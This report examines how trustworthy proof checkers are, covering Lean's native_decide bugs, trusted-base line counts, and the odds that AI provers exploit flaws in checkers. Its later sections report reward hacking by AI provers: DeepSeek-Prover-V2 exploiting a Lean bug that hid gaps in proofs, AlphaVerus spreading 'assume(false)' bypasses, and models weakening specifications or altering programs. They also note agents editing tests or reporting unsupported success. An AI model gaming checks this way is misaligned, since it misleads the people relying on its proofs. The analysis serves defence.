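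When decide works, the proof is very short. As Kyle Miller explains in *About native_decide* (Moreira-Rosa, 2025), the tactic uses "true = true" as a proof of "the procedure's answer = true". The kernel evaluates the procedure to check that the two statements agree, and an independent checker can repeat this evaluation. The main drawback is speed. Moreira-Rosa replaced native evaluation in one project with a proof that the kernel checks, and found the new version about ten times slower.

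Lean's kernel has built-in arithmetic because Lean defines natural numbers by counting up from 0, and evaluating even modest arithmetic from that definition would take far too long. In *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025), Carneiro attributes two soundness bugs to the kernel's growing list of built-in operations. *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) adds a 128 MB limit on the size of numbers the kernel computes, because a short proof could otherwise make it compute a number that takes up many gigabytes. A faster kernel evaluator can therefore also enlarge the trusted base, and a theorem's list of axioms won't show this.

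### Bugs in Rocq's faster evaluators

Rocq's kernel has two evaluators that are faster than its ordinary one. The vm_compute evaluator translates terms into bytecode for an interpreter written in C, while native_compute translates them into OCaml and compiles the result to machine code. The kernel accepts their output directly, without adding an axiom.

Rocq's developers keep a public list of serious bugs, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, named after the system's former name. The edition for version 8.20 has a section on evaluators with 19 fixed bugs. Fifteen of them were only in the faster evaluators, two were only in the ordinary one, and two were in all three. Some of the mistakes were simple:

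- The bytecode evaluator confused some values of data types that had more than 256 constructors (basic ways to build a value). Rocq can prove that different constructors give different values, so treating two of them as equal leads to a contradiction.
- To make names acceptable to OCaml, native_compute wrote the Greek letter α as \_\_U03b1\_, which a user could also choose as a name. Two separate definitions could then become one, and an exploit used this to identify True with False.
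- When native_compute compared two function types, it compared the wrong parts of them. This bug lasted from version 8.5 to 8.16.0, and the developers describe its risk as "systematic".

Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, contains neither of the faster evaluators, so rechecking a proof with it guards against most of these bugs. It might not have guarded against a multiplication bug on 32-bit machines. A forum post, *Old Critical Bug described as affecting virtual machine*, reproduces the bug by multiplying 2³² by 2³¹. All three evaluators gave 2⁶⁴ instead of 2⁶³. According to the developers' list, coqchk was unaffected because it has no bytecode interpreter. That reason looks doubtful, since the ordinary evaluator gave the same wrong answer.

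Lean has no close equivalent of vm_compute. In Mitra's thread, Chris Bailey doubts that more programming effort alone would produce one, because Lean's kernel often has to work out types and compare terms in the middle of an evaluation. Bailey tried to adapt a faster design, but it had to convert its internal values back into ordinary terms so often that it lost its speed advantage.

### Accepting the answer of compiled code

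With native_decide, Lean compiles a true-or-false expression, runs it, and adds an axiom that the result was "true". This can be several orders of magnitude faster than decide. But the compiled code may differ from the definition that the kernel uses, because Lean lets programmers attach a faster implementation to a function. Usually nobody has proved that the two are equivalent.

A thread from December 2025, *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, by cmlsharp, gives a small example that sums the array [1, 2, 3] with a stopping position of 5. The logical definition treats a position beyond the end of the array as the end, which gives 6, but the compiled version returned the starting value, 0. Combining the two results proves that 6 = 0. A developer posted a fix within about an hour. Claude Code then found that the fixed version could crash on other out-of-range positions.

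The Trail of Bits proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exploited the same kind of disagreement in a string function called String.Pos.Raw.extract. The firm's researchers found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method. In their proof, Lean's ordinary evaluator shows that a tiny piece of a string is empty. native_decide then runs the compiled function and adds an axiom that the same piece is the whole string.

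The kernel worked correctly here. A kernel by definition accepts axioms without proof, and this axiom contradicts what the ordinary evaluator proved. A perfect kernel would reach the same conclusion if the user allowed that axiom. Running more kernels wouldn't help unless the recipient also rejects such axioms, which comparator can do.

The axiom list for the false proof contains Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, named after the theorem (`flt`) and the tactic that added the axiom. A reader can't tell from the list that this axiom is false, because a legitimate proof that used `native_decide` would have a similar entry. The reader can see that the theorem depends on compiled code, which a three-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem should not need.

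When given huge positions, the function could also read memory that Lean had already released. Lean's developers merged a fix for this about three hours after the report, and fixed the disagreement after five days. Both fixes are in version 4.34.0.

Szeider had to avoid the same kind of disagreement in a tool that checks certificates while the solver is still writing them. The tool turned 174 TB of certificates for a problem about points in the plane into Lean theorems without storing the certificates. Its compiled code reads each piece of the certificate from the solver, but a mathematical definition can't describe what will arrive, so the compiled result might have contradicted an ordinary definition of the reading function. He instead declared a constant with a hidden value and proved that the check is sound for every possible stream of data, so a corrupted stream can only make the check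 fail. The reading code adds 171 lines to the trusted base.

Isabelle's eval method is similar to native_decide. It translates definitions into ML, compiles and runs them, and accepts the result as an oracle theorem, which is tagged as produced by outside code. Isabelle already runs on an ML compiler, so eval mainly adds the translation to ML to the trusted computing base, including any ML code that users have substituted for a definition.

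### When to allow native evaluation

Mathlib doesn't allow native_decide, but AI provers have used it in their own proofs. *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025) names Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5, and says that most of their uses are benign, typically small calculations for the base cases of a proof. GasStationManager wrote instructions for Claude to replace each use with an explicit proof. Claude eventually succeeded on all the proofs tested, which were Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a few proofs by Kimina Prover.

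It seems right to demand this of a model. If the calculation is small, the model loses little by giving a proof the kernel can check, and the recipient need not wonder whether the model found a mismatch between two versions of a function. In the same thread, Kim Morrison prefers that developers of AI provers turn native_decide off by default.

Replacing native evaluation doesn't work for the largest calculations. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, points out that the kernel would struggle with a multi-gigabyte record of a certificate check just as it would with the certificate itself. He considers native evaluation reasonable when the user controls all the code that runs and an attacker controls only the input. A certificate checker meets this condition, but an arbitrary program from a model doesn't.

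Some tools, such as *PBLean* (2026), let the user choose between building an explicit proof for the kernel and running a verified checker as compiled code. *PBLean* checks certificates for constraints on sums of 0-or-1 variables, and its compiled checker scales to proofs with thousands of steps.

### How bv_decide works

Lean (2024) introduced the bv_decide tactic in version 4.12.0 for claims about bit-vectors. Amazon Web Services has used it to verify cryptographic code in ARM assembly language. Suppose the claim is that x + x is even for every 8-bit x. In outline, the tactic works as follows:

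1. It simplifies the claim by rewriting. If this is enough to prove the claim, the tactic stops here and adds no axiom.
2. It bit-blasts what remains, which means replacing x with eight true-or-false variables and the addition with a logic circuit. The lowest bit of the sum is then "x₀ or x₀, but not both", where x₀ is the lowest bit of x.
3. It negates the claim and writes the result as clauses. Here the negation says that the sum's lowest bit is true.
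4. An external SAT solver reports that the clauses have no solution and writes a certificate.
5. Compiled Lean code repeats the bit-blasting and runs a verified checker on the certificate. Lean adds the answer, "true", as an axiom.
6. A soundness theorem, proved in advance, turns that answer into a proof of the claim.

The repeated bit-blasting in step 5 connects the clauses to the original claim. Without it, the certificate would show only that some set of clauses has no solution.

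A bug in the SAT solver can't make bv_decide prove a false claim, whereas Dafny and Verus accept their solver's answer without checking it. However, bv_decide could still prove a false claim if there were a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime, or an incorrect replacement for a library function the checker uses. Those functions all come with Lean, so people can review them. Lean's manual calls this larger trusted base "still fixed and vetted" and describes tactics such as bv_decide as generally trustworthy.

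Carneiro, in *ofReduceBool and all that* (2025), suspected that bv_decide used native evaluation more often than necessary, since the kernel could check small certificates. Böving replied that most circuits from practical problems have at least hundreds of nodes and some have millions, and that the bit-blaster relies on hash tables that the kernel evaluates slowly. Böving estimated that a kernel-only mode would help perhaps 0.1% of users.

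### One axiom for each computation

Until 2026, every use of native evaluation in Lean relied on the same general axiom, ofReduceBool, which amounted to assuming that whatever answer the compiled code gave was correct. The kernel called the compiled code to get that answer. Lean later added another axiom, trustCompiler, because people could still use native evaluation without Lean detecting it, as James Hanson recalls in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?* (2026). Even then, release notes in the Lean Language Reference record a bug that could leave trustCompiler out of a theorem's axiom list.

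A more basic problem was that the list couldn't distinguish a good use from a bad one. Carneiro demonstrated this with a short file:

1. It defines a value called lie as false, and defines prog as lie.
2. It tells the compiler, through an annotation that applies only in one part of the file, to replace lie with true.
3. Native evaluation says that prog is true and the definition says that it is false, so the file proves False.
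4. It redefines the bv_decide command to use this contradiction.

After that, "by bv_decide" proved False. The only axiom listed was ofReduceBool, which every legitimate use of bv_decide also required. The annotation no longer applied, so printing the definitions and checking them for annotations revealed nothing unusual. Carneiro concluded that the axiom was nearly useless for judging whether to trust a proof, except when it was absent.

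Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a different design in February, and *Lean 4.29.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) introduced it in March. The tactic now runs the computation itself and adds an axiom for that one result. Users can click on the axiom's name in the editor to find the tactic that added it. For a theorem called bv_axiomCheck, the list changed as follows:

| | Axioms besides Lean's three standard ones |
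|---|---|
| Before 4.29 | Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler |
| From 4.29 | bv_axiomCheck.\_native.bv_decide.ax_1_5 |

With the new design, Carneiro's file should produce an axiom that prog is true. Anyone could compare this axiom with the definition of prog and see that the axiom is false. The change doesn't make compiled code more reliable, though, and the Trail of Bits proof worked on versions that already included the change.

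The change also simplified the kernel, which no longer needed to call compiled code. Lean deprecated the old mechanism and later removed it in version 4.35.0.

The lists can now be very long. Szeider's largest imports depend on hundreds of thousands of native-evaluation axioms, but he argues that their number is unimportant because they all rely on the same compiler and runtime. This is true of his tool, which runs the same checker every time. But the number could matter if a model wrote a new program for each axiom, because each program might use a different faulty function.

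### Verified evaluation

The most direct way to make native evaluation trustworthy would be to verify the compiler. In Voss's thread, Carneiro describes a difficulty specific to Lean. The compiler and the kernel each start from an earlier form of a definition, which Lean doesn't store, so a checker given only the finished files can't reconstruct how the two versions are related. Voss guessed in May 2025 that verifying the compiler might cost tens of millions of dollars in labour. That estimate is probably too high now that Claude has written a verified kernel under supervision. But Böving says the developers don't want to repair proofs every time they change the compiler, and thinks a separate, trustworthy engine for native computation is more realistic.

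Other systems already have verified code that runs fast. For example, cake_lpr is a certificate checker whose correctness proof in the prover HOL4 covers its machine code. Subercaseaux and colleagues used it in a Lean formalization of a result about points in the plane and recorded its verdicts as axioms. Szeider notes that unverified code connects the checker's verdict to the Lean statement, so a mistake there could add an axiom about the wrong formula. In his own tool, that connection is proved, but the compiler is unverified.

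Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, avoids both problems by putting a fast evaluator in the kernel and including it in the kernel's soundness proof. The user supplies theorems that describe how a function computes, and the evaluator runs the function and returns a theorem that gives the result. The soundness proof can cover the kernel's machine code because Candle's developers compiled the kernel with CakeML, a verified compiler. The evaluator handles only simple programs over numbers and pairs. To run any other program, such as a checker that works on trees or strings, the user must first rewrite it in that form and prove that the two versions agree.

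## What size measures and how well it predicts soundness bugs

People usually measure the size of a trusted base in lines of code. These figures are hard to compare because people counting the same tool can disagree about which code to include.

### Counting the lines

HOL Light's kernel is the standard example of a small one. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* gives its size as about 400 lines of OCaml. An online guide to HOL Light gives 396 lines of code for a version from September 2016, plus 128 blank lines and 148 lines of comments, so the whole file is 672 lines.

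For Lean, even the boundary of the trusted base is uncertain. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked on Lean's forum how many lines of code users have to trust. Dvořák wanted to exclude the editor and native evaluation, but include the code that makes native evaluation show up in a theorem's list of axioms. Floris van Doorn guessed that the kernel has about 20,000 lines and added that the boundary between it and the rest of Lean isn't entirely sharp.

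*Touring the MetaCoq Project (Invited Paper)* (Sozeau, 2021) gives the size of Rocq's kernel as about 20,000 lines of OCaml, plus 10,000 lines of C for the interpreter behind vm_compute. A talk abstract from SPLASH (2022), a programming conference, gives 18,000 lines for the OCaml alone.

The figures for SMT-based verifiers are much larger. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), a paper about verifying cryptographic hardware, puts Z3 and cvc5 at hundreds of thousands of lines each. Milnes, in *APAS-VERUS*, a talk about using AI to verify a textbook's algorithms, estimates that Verus, Z3, Rust and the libraries together easily come to two million lines.

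| Software | Lines | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light kernel | about 400 | OCaml code | Harrison |
| Minimal checker for machine-code proofs | 2,668 | C code, axioms and definitions | *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* |
| nanoda and lean4lean | 6,000–8,000 each | whole checker, including code that prints terms | Dvořák |
| Official Lean kernel | about 20,000 | a guess from the forum | Dvořák |
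| Rocq kernel | about 30,000 | OCaml and C code | Sozeau |
| Boogie | over 30,000 | C# code | Parthasarathy and colleagues |
| Z3 | hundreds of thousands | whole solver | *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* |
| Dafny | more than Boogie and Z3 together | both tools, plus Dafny's own translation and axioms | the two rows above |
| Verus | about 2 million | Verus, Z3, Rust and libraries | Milnes |

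The two-million-line figure greatly overstates how much code could make Verus accept a false statement. It includes all of Rust, but Verus's verdict depends only on parts such as the parser and type checker. The optimizer and code generator matter only when someone runs the program. The standard library's code also matters little to the verdict, because Verus mostly relies on assumed specifications of it. The estimate is also loose, since the size of Rust's compiler and standard library alone is given as about 4.5 million lines on another slide in the same talk.

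The figure for HOL Light leaves out the OCaml compiler, so comparing it with two million lines makes the gap look like 5,000 to one. Without compilers on either side, an SMT-based verifier has roughly 1,000 times as much trusted code as HOL Light, but only 10 to 50 times as much as Lean.

### Why a smaller base should be safer

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Andrew Appel and colleagues wanted to learn how small a useful checker could be. They built one for proof-carrying code, in which a stranger sends a machine-code program with a proof that it is safe to run. "Safe" means that the program never executes an illegal instruction or uses memory outside an allowed range. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, so a bug in the checker could let in a malicious program.

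Appel and colleagues had some evidence that larger systems have more security bugs. The first web browsers to run Java averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines, and systems for running Java programs had 50,000 to 200,000 lines. At the browsers' rate, such a system would have 17 to 67 security bugs, while their finished checker, with 2,668 lines, would have about one.

Only 803 of those lines are C code. Someone also has to read the other 1,865, which state the axioms, describe the SPARC processor's instructions and define safety. The line counts for HOL Light and Lean include nothing of this kind, although a proof about SPARC programs in either system would need similar definitions.

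The team sometimes added code to make the rest easier to read. The checker stores formulas as a graph, and the axioms and definitions would have taken up 22,270 nodes, which nobody could read reliably. The team added a parser so that they could write them as ordinary text instead. The parser takes 428 lines, more than half of the C code. Another 55 lines of built-in arithmetic avoided millions of lines of axioms. The C code compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough that a patient person could compare them with the source and catch any error the compiler had introduced.

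*Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) makes a similar case for HOL Light. Its kernel is short and readable, and many computer scientists, logicians and mathematicians have studied it, so there is good reason to believe that it has no bugs. No one could say this of Z3, because no one has read all of it that carefully.

A small program also takes less work to verify. The research group Trustworthy Systems needed 200,000 lines of proof to verify 7,500 lines of C in the seL4 operating-system kernel, and the whole project took about 25 person-years. At that ratio, Boogie would need 800,000 lines of proof. Parthasarathy and colleagues considered verifying the existing Boogie code impractical, partly because C# lacks a formal definition.

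AI is making this advantage less important. Milnes, working with AI agents, verified textbook algorithms with only about 1.1 lines of specification and proof for each line of executable code. Such algorithms are much easier to verify than an operating system or a solver, but larger programs are probably becoming easier to verify too.

### Where line counts mislead

At the early browsers' rate of one bug per 3,000 lines, Rocq's kernel would have about ten bugs. Its developers have fixed 19 in the evaluators alone. The SPLASH abstract reports an average of one critical bug a year, and later slides from EuroProofNet, a European research network, give about the same rate. The current line count can't account for this history, because each new feature can introduce new bugs.

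Much smaller kernels have had bugs too. Harrison describes two kinds from HOL, the family of provers that includes HOL Light. One was a missing check on definitions. Suppose someone defines c as the claim "all elements of type α are equal", where α can stand for any type. Then c is true if α has only one element but false if α is the type of truth values, so a kernel that accepts this definition can prove that true equals false. To prevent this, the kernel must check that every type variable in the definition also appears in the type of c, which early versions of HOL didn't do.

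The other kind involves different variables with the same name. For example, a function might take a truth value x, ignore it and return another variable, also called x, of type α. If we replace α with the type of truth values, the two variables become identical, and a kernel that didn't first rename one of them would turn the function into one that returns its input. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives have involved renaming variables. The HOL Light function that handles this case has about 20 lines, but they are probably harder to get right than most of the other 380.

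Checkers for the proof language Metamath do little more than substitute strings of symbols, yet some of the main ones have had soundness bugs. Makarius, an Isabelle developer, wrote on the project's mailing list that no prover with Isabelle's type of kernel had been completely correct at any time in recent decades.

The number of known bugs also depends on how hard people have looked. Metamath has few users, so its checkers could have few known bugs only because few people have studied them. The Lean 3 kernel had no known soundness bugs, but nobody had searched it with the AI models that found bugs in Lean and Rocq in 2026. We don't know how many bugs such a search would have found in 2020.

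Milnes gives an example from outside theorem proving. Anthropic's Mythos model found 189 bugs in Rust's compiler and standard library, and 271 in the Firefox browser, which has about nine times as much code. That is one bug per 24,000 lines for Rust and one per 148,000 for Firefox. The rate for early Java browsers was roughly 50 times Firefox's, though that rate covers only security bugs and comes from different searches. So multiplying a line count by any one of these rates could give a very misleading estimate.

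A large component can also be less dangerous than a small one. Rocq's kernel is an OCaml program, so the OCaml compiler belongs to the trusted base. But Sozeau wrote in 2021 that Rocq's developers had never had to blame the compiler for a proof of False, even though the much smaller kernel was producing about one a year. One reason is probably that the compiler normally compiles only the kernel's source code, which the author of a proof can't change. The exception is native_compute, which also uses the compiler on terms from the proof.

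### What else to measure

It would be more informative to count only the code that a proof's author can reach, and to consider how freely the author can choose that code's input. For example, Verus's queries never reach Z3's recent bug with finite sets. Lean's kernel has far less code, but a metaprogram can send it definitions that the rest of Lean would reject, as the Collatz exploit did. Reachable code is difficult to measure for an SMT-based verifier because the program's author influences the queries only through the front end. The front end limits which parts of the solver the author can use, but it is also part of the trusted base.

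Whether a proof's author is trying to deceive the checker also matters. Appel and colleagues didn't share Pollack's view that compiler bugs are a minor worry, because in computer security an attacker can study the checker and its compiler, find a bug and design a proof to trigger it. They had used Twelf, a larger system, for years without seeing it accept an invalid proof, but acknowledged that they had never deliberately attacked it.

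A long record without bugs is better evidence if the code has barely changed. HOL Light's kernel had about 400 lines in 2006 and 396 in 2016, so years of use and review have tested much the same code. Boogie's repository, by contrast, had more than 5,000 commits by 2021, according to Parthasarathy and colleagues. Rocq's kernel has grown partly because its developers try not to break old proofs, which makes it hard to remove anything.

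The complexity of the logic matters separately from the length of the code. Sozeau attributes Rocq's inconsistencies to programming errors and unforeseen interactions between subsystems, and reports that nobody had found a contradiction in the implemented rules in 30 years. Ten features form 45 pairs that can interact, and 20 form 190, so a short addition to a kernel with many features can be riskier than a long addition to a simple one. Experts also make mistakes when they reason about these logics on paper. Carneiro had to downgrade a theorem about Lean's types to a conjecture after finding an error in an earlier proof, although the consistency of Lean's logic didn't depend on that theorem.

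Line counts are especially misleading when several programs check the same result. The cryptographic hardware project behind *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* had earlier sent 363 queries to both Z3 and cvc5, and the solvers never disagreed. The second solver added hundreds of thousands of lines of code but made the result more trustworthy. If each solver were wrong once in 10,000 queries, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same query once in 100 million. Real errors are less independent, and the same Python code prepared the queries for both solvers, so an error in that code could have affected both results.

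Independent code can also help within a single tool. *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation* (2024) describes a program that checks whether compiled code is equivalent to the compiler's input. About 70,000 of its roughly 400,000 lines belong to the trusted base. One part translates machine code into a graph, and a separately written part does the same for the compiler's intermediate code. A mistake in only one part would probably make the two graphs differ, so the tool would usually reject a correct translation instead of accepting a wrong one. The developers rarely encountered soundness bugs in either part over several person-years of work.

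This benefit depends on how independently people wrote the programs, as the bugs shared by Lean's checkers illustrate. Lean4Lean is "not really an independent implementation", according to its own documentation.

The length of a verified component matters much less than what the proof covers. In 2006, Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of HOL Light's own kernel. The model left out the rules for definitions, so the proof couldn't have caught a missing condition like the one in early versions of HOL. The model also only approximated the kernel's OCaml code.

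Appel and colleagues noted that any prover capable of verifying their checker would probably have a larger trusted base than the checker. They still thought such a proof worthwhile, because users would continue to rely on the same 2,668 lines, and a mistake in the larger prover would matter only if it hid an existing bug.

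## What changes when a model searches for anything that passes

People who submit a proof usually believe it, so a bug in the checker helps them only by accident. An AI prover generates many attempts and keeps whichever ones the checker accepts, so any flaw in the checker is one more way to succeed. The risk depends on how often the model finds a flaw compared with a valid proof.

### The odds that an accepted proof is invalid

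Suppose that a share v of a model's attempts at a goal are valid proofs, and that a share e are invalid but pass the checker anyway. The share of accepted proofs that are invalid is then:

e / (v + e)

If e is one in a million, the result depends heavily on how hard the goal is for the model:

| Valid attempts (v) | Accepted proofs that are invalid |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
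| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| none, because the goal is false | 100% |

False goals are common in software verification, because "this program meets its specification" is false whenever the program has a relevant bug. They also occur in mathematics. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants. They confirmed 398 defects, including statements with counterexamples, though some defects may be counted more than once because the variants overlap.

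A model can also try the same goal many times. Over N attempts at a false goal, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

With e at one in a million, this probability is 1% for 10,000 attempts, 63% for a million and over 99% for five million. Large numbers of attempts are normal. According to *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a forum thread that Jiang (2025) started, DeepSeek allowed its prover up to 1,024 attempts at each of about 657 competition problems. That is up to about 670,000 attempts, which at this value of e would have about an even chance of including an invalid proof that passes.

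More searching also makes the accepted proofs less reliable as a group. If half of 1,000 goals are false and v is one in a thousand for the true ones, a model that makes 10,000 attempts per goal gets accepted proofs of nearly all the true goals and about five of the false ones. With the same checker and a million attempts per goal, it gets accepted proofs of about 316 false goals, so 39% of the goals it seems to have proved are false.

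Nobody knows e for a real checker, but one could estimate it by giving the model goals known to be false. If none of three million attempts passes, one can be 95% confident that e is below one in a million, at least for that model and similar goals.

### How training raises the odds

These calculations treat e as fixed, but training can raise it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is the checker's verdict, an invalid proof that passes gets the same reward as a valid one.

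Suppose one trick works on every goal, while honest attempts succeed one time in 1,000. In a simplified form of training, each strategy's share of attempts is proportional to the rewards it earned in the previous round. The odds of using the trick then grow a thousandfold per round. A trick that starts at one attempt in a million reaches one in 1,000 after the first round, half after the second and 99.9% after the third.

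The trick spreads more slowly in real training, because real training takes smaller steps and honest attempts improve too. If honest attempts succeed half the time, the trick's odds only double each round, and it takes about 20 rounds to reach half of all attempts. So tricks should spread fastest when a model trains on goals that are too hard for it.

In the forum thread *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) explains that a model can find a bug by trying millions of things at random and then learn to repeat whatever worked, without any devious plan. Rute also points out that if a model found a very easy trick, its training would collapse and the developers wouldn't release the model. Public evidence therefore probably leaves out many of the most blatant cases.

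The obvious remedy is to use a strict checker during training. In Rute (2025), *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, the forum user GasStationManager recommends this to every lab that trains provers, because correcting a model after an expensive training run is harder. But Chris Bailey replied in the other thread that rechecking a proof along with everything it depends on is too slow for a training loop. Rute suggests routinely running a faster check that trusts stored copies of the libraries, with a full recheck every night or week. This seems reasonable for catching mistakes in a library, but in less than a week a model could learn to rely on a trick that passes the fast check.

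### When a second checker helps

Let c be the chance that a second checker accepts an invalid proof that the first accepted. The share of attempts that are invalid but pass both is e × c. If the checkers' errors are independent, c is just the second checker's own error rate and the product is tiny, as in the earlier calculation for Z3 and cvc5. But if half of the first checker's failures have a cause that the second shares, c is at least one half, so the second checker removes at most half of the invalid proofs that the first accepted.

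Training on both checkers' verdicts makes this worse, because the only invalid proofs it rewards are those that pass both. The model will then drift towards proofs that depend on mistakes the checkers share.

Independent checkers are hard to produce, even for people who try. For most of his certificate formats, Philipp had separate AI agents write two checkers, using different data structures and proof tools. But the agents that wrote the second checker read the formal definitions behind the first, so he describes the two as not isolated. A misunderstanding in those definitions could end up in both checkers.

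### What a model can find

An invalid success can come from a verification bypass, a weakened specification or a soundness bug. They call for different defences:

| | What happens | What catches it | Would a smaller trusted base help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification bypass | the tool accepts a claim without proof | a search for bypass features, or a list of axioms | no |
| Weakened specification | the proof is valid, but the claim is easier than the intended one | comparison with the original, or a careful reader | no |
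| Soundness bug | the tool accepts a false claim as proved | an independent check of the reasoning | yes |

An agent that controls its own computer may also edit the tests or report a success that no check supports. Philipp guards against this by having a separate agent rerun every check from a clean start.

### Bypasses and altered claims

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) gives a clear example of a bypass spreading. The system uses the language model Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs into Verus. It stores successful translations and shows them to the model as examples in later rounds, without retraining it. Filters normally remove bad translations before the system stores them.

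The researchers switched the filters off for a test on 100 programs. At first the model used "assume(false)", a statement that makes Verus accept anything, in only one program. That program became an example, and soon the model used the statement in all 100. Its use grew as in the calculation above, even though nothing changed inside the model.

Banning the statement didn't end the problem. The model then left small gaps in the specifications it translated, or used rarer debugging features such as one that permits infinite loops. (A function that never returns can't violate its postcondition.) Aggarwal and colleagues therefore use three filters:

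1. A text search rejects known bypasses and trivial preconditions.
2. A language model compares the translated program and specification with the originals.
3. Another model tries to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that always returns an empty array. If it succeeds, the system discards the translation.

The last filter is useful because it can detect a bad specification without a correct one to compare it against. It produced 579 pairs, each made up of a specification and a trivial program that met it, while the system's final collection had only 247 good translations.

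*AutoVerus* (Yang, Li et al., 2024) gave GPT-4o an easier task, which was to add only the proof to Rust code that came with a specification. Even so, 326 of the model's 2,637 candidates (12.4%) were unsafe, meaning that they changed the code, changed the specification or contained a bypass. A model can therefore produce such candidates at a high rate without any training that rewards them. The 12.4% covers all candidates, including those that Verus would have rejected anyway, so it isn't an estimate of e.

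Some of these changes look like tidying. In one program, a loop sets a sum to 0 when i is 0 and adds a[i] on every later pass. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 tended to set the sum to 0 before the loop and then add a[i] on every pass, which includes a[0] in the total when the original leaves it out.

Claude models did something similar in Dafny. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which the model changed the line `b := a + 1` to `b := a`. The model's invariant was that b is at most n. With the new line, this holds at the start of the loop if a is at most n, whereas the original line requires a to be less than n. Dafny may then correctly verify the altered program, which is not the one the model was asked to verify.

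Earlier researchers used improvised checks to catch models' changes to the original program. Banerjee and colleagues say that these checks missed cases and so inflated some published success rates. Their tool uses Dafny's parser to remove the annotations from the model's answer and requires the remaining program to be identical to the original.

A Lean file can change what a claim means without changing its text. Rute gives a two-line example that redefines addition on natural numbers and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The example passes the build, lean4checker and the axiom check because the proof is valid for the new meaning of "+".

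People also write weak specifications by mistake, and a model that searches for anything that passes will tend to find the gap. One problem in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerned the smallest period of a repeating word. It assumed that no number smaller than N was a period, but under the formal definition 0 is a period of every word, so the assumptions contradicted each other and a trivial proof was enough. In Philipp's project, one checker's specification at first didn't cover what the checker printed. A test version with two exit calls swapped passed verification and printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate.

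### The Lean bug that DeepSeek's prover exploited

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared to set a record on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, in April 2025. A day later, Wang Jingting noted in Jiang's thread that two of the proofs printed in DeepSeek's paper proved almost nothing. Both used a Lean command that searches the library for a useful lemma. If the search fails, the command leaves a gap in the proof, as "sorry" does.

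Lean normally warns about such gaps. But DeepSeek used Lean 4.9, in which an unresolved detail about universes, the types of types, could suppress the warning. Lean then reported no error, even though it had not added the theorem to its records and the kernel had not accepted it. Forum users found a third false proof among the 439 solutions that DeepSeek had released for another benchmark, miniF2F. The other 438 passed the users' checks.

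Rute's summary and the thread explain which checks would have caught the false proofs:

| Check | Result in Lean 4.9 |
|---|---|
| Reading Lean's error messages and warnings | nothing wrong |
| Building the project | nothing wrong |
| lean4checker | nothing wrong, since the theorem isn't in the file it checks |
| Listing the theorem's axioms | Lean reports that the theorem doesn't exist |
| Comparing the file with the original statement | the theorem is missing |

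One flaw therefore got past three checks that might have seemed independent. For this kind of failure, c was close to 1.

Patrick Massot, another forum user, objected to calling this a soundness bug, since the kernel had made no mistake. He was right about the kernel, but DeepSeek apparently judged proofs by Lean's messages, as it had with the previous version of its prover. The code that produced those messages was therefore part of DeepSeek's trusted base, and a defect in that code made false statements count as proved. The small size of Lean's kernel did not prevent this, because the false proofs were counted without passing the kernel's check.

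The model probably learned the trick in training. Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous version, hadn't seen the search command in any of that version's proofs. The two PutnamBench proofs also took a pointless detour through cardinal numbers, which triggered the bug. DeepSeek's paper had described this detour as a skill that its 7-billion-parameter model discovered through reinforcement learning. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that this trick is why that model solved some problems that the 671-billion-parameter one couldn't.

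However, the model didn't learn to use the trick everywhere, which Bailey found interesting because it worked so reliably. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", a stronger claim than this case supports.

The smaller model was still producing false proofs in 2026. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran it on PutnamBench and listed the axioms of every proof that compiled. Some proofs had passed a search for the word "sorry" but still contained a hidden gap:

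| Attempts per problem | False proofs from plain sampling | False proofs from tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the counts to the search method, though one might expect the tree search to find more false proofs because it uses Lean's verdicts to decide where to look next.

The formula for N attempts can also be checked against these numbers. If every attempt at every problem had the same small chance of producing a false proof, four times as many attempts would give almost four times as many false proofs, but the number only about doubled. The trick must come up much more often on some problems than on others, so e can be low on average even when false proofs are common on a few problems.

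### Filters or a smaller base

None of these models needed a bug in an SMT solver or a kernel. Aggarwal and colleagues' model used bypasses and weak specifications, and many of the unsafe candidates in the other projects changed the program. Checking that the theorem existed and which axioms it used would have exposed DeepSeek's false proofs. This suggests that filters matter more than the size of the trusted base. A lab with neither good filters nor a small trusted base should almost certainly start with the filters.

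But the evidence comes mostly from filters, which detect only what they were designed to detect. If a candidate in the Verus projects had exploited one of the soundness bugs in Verus's front end, it would have looked like an ordinary success. So we can't tell from these projects how often a model exploits such bugs. Stérin's search and the Collatz case are evidence that models can help find bugs even in kernels, although Stérin was looking for bugs.

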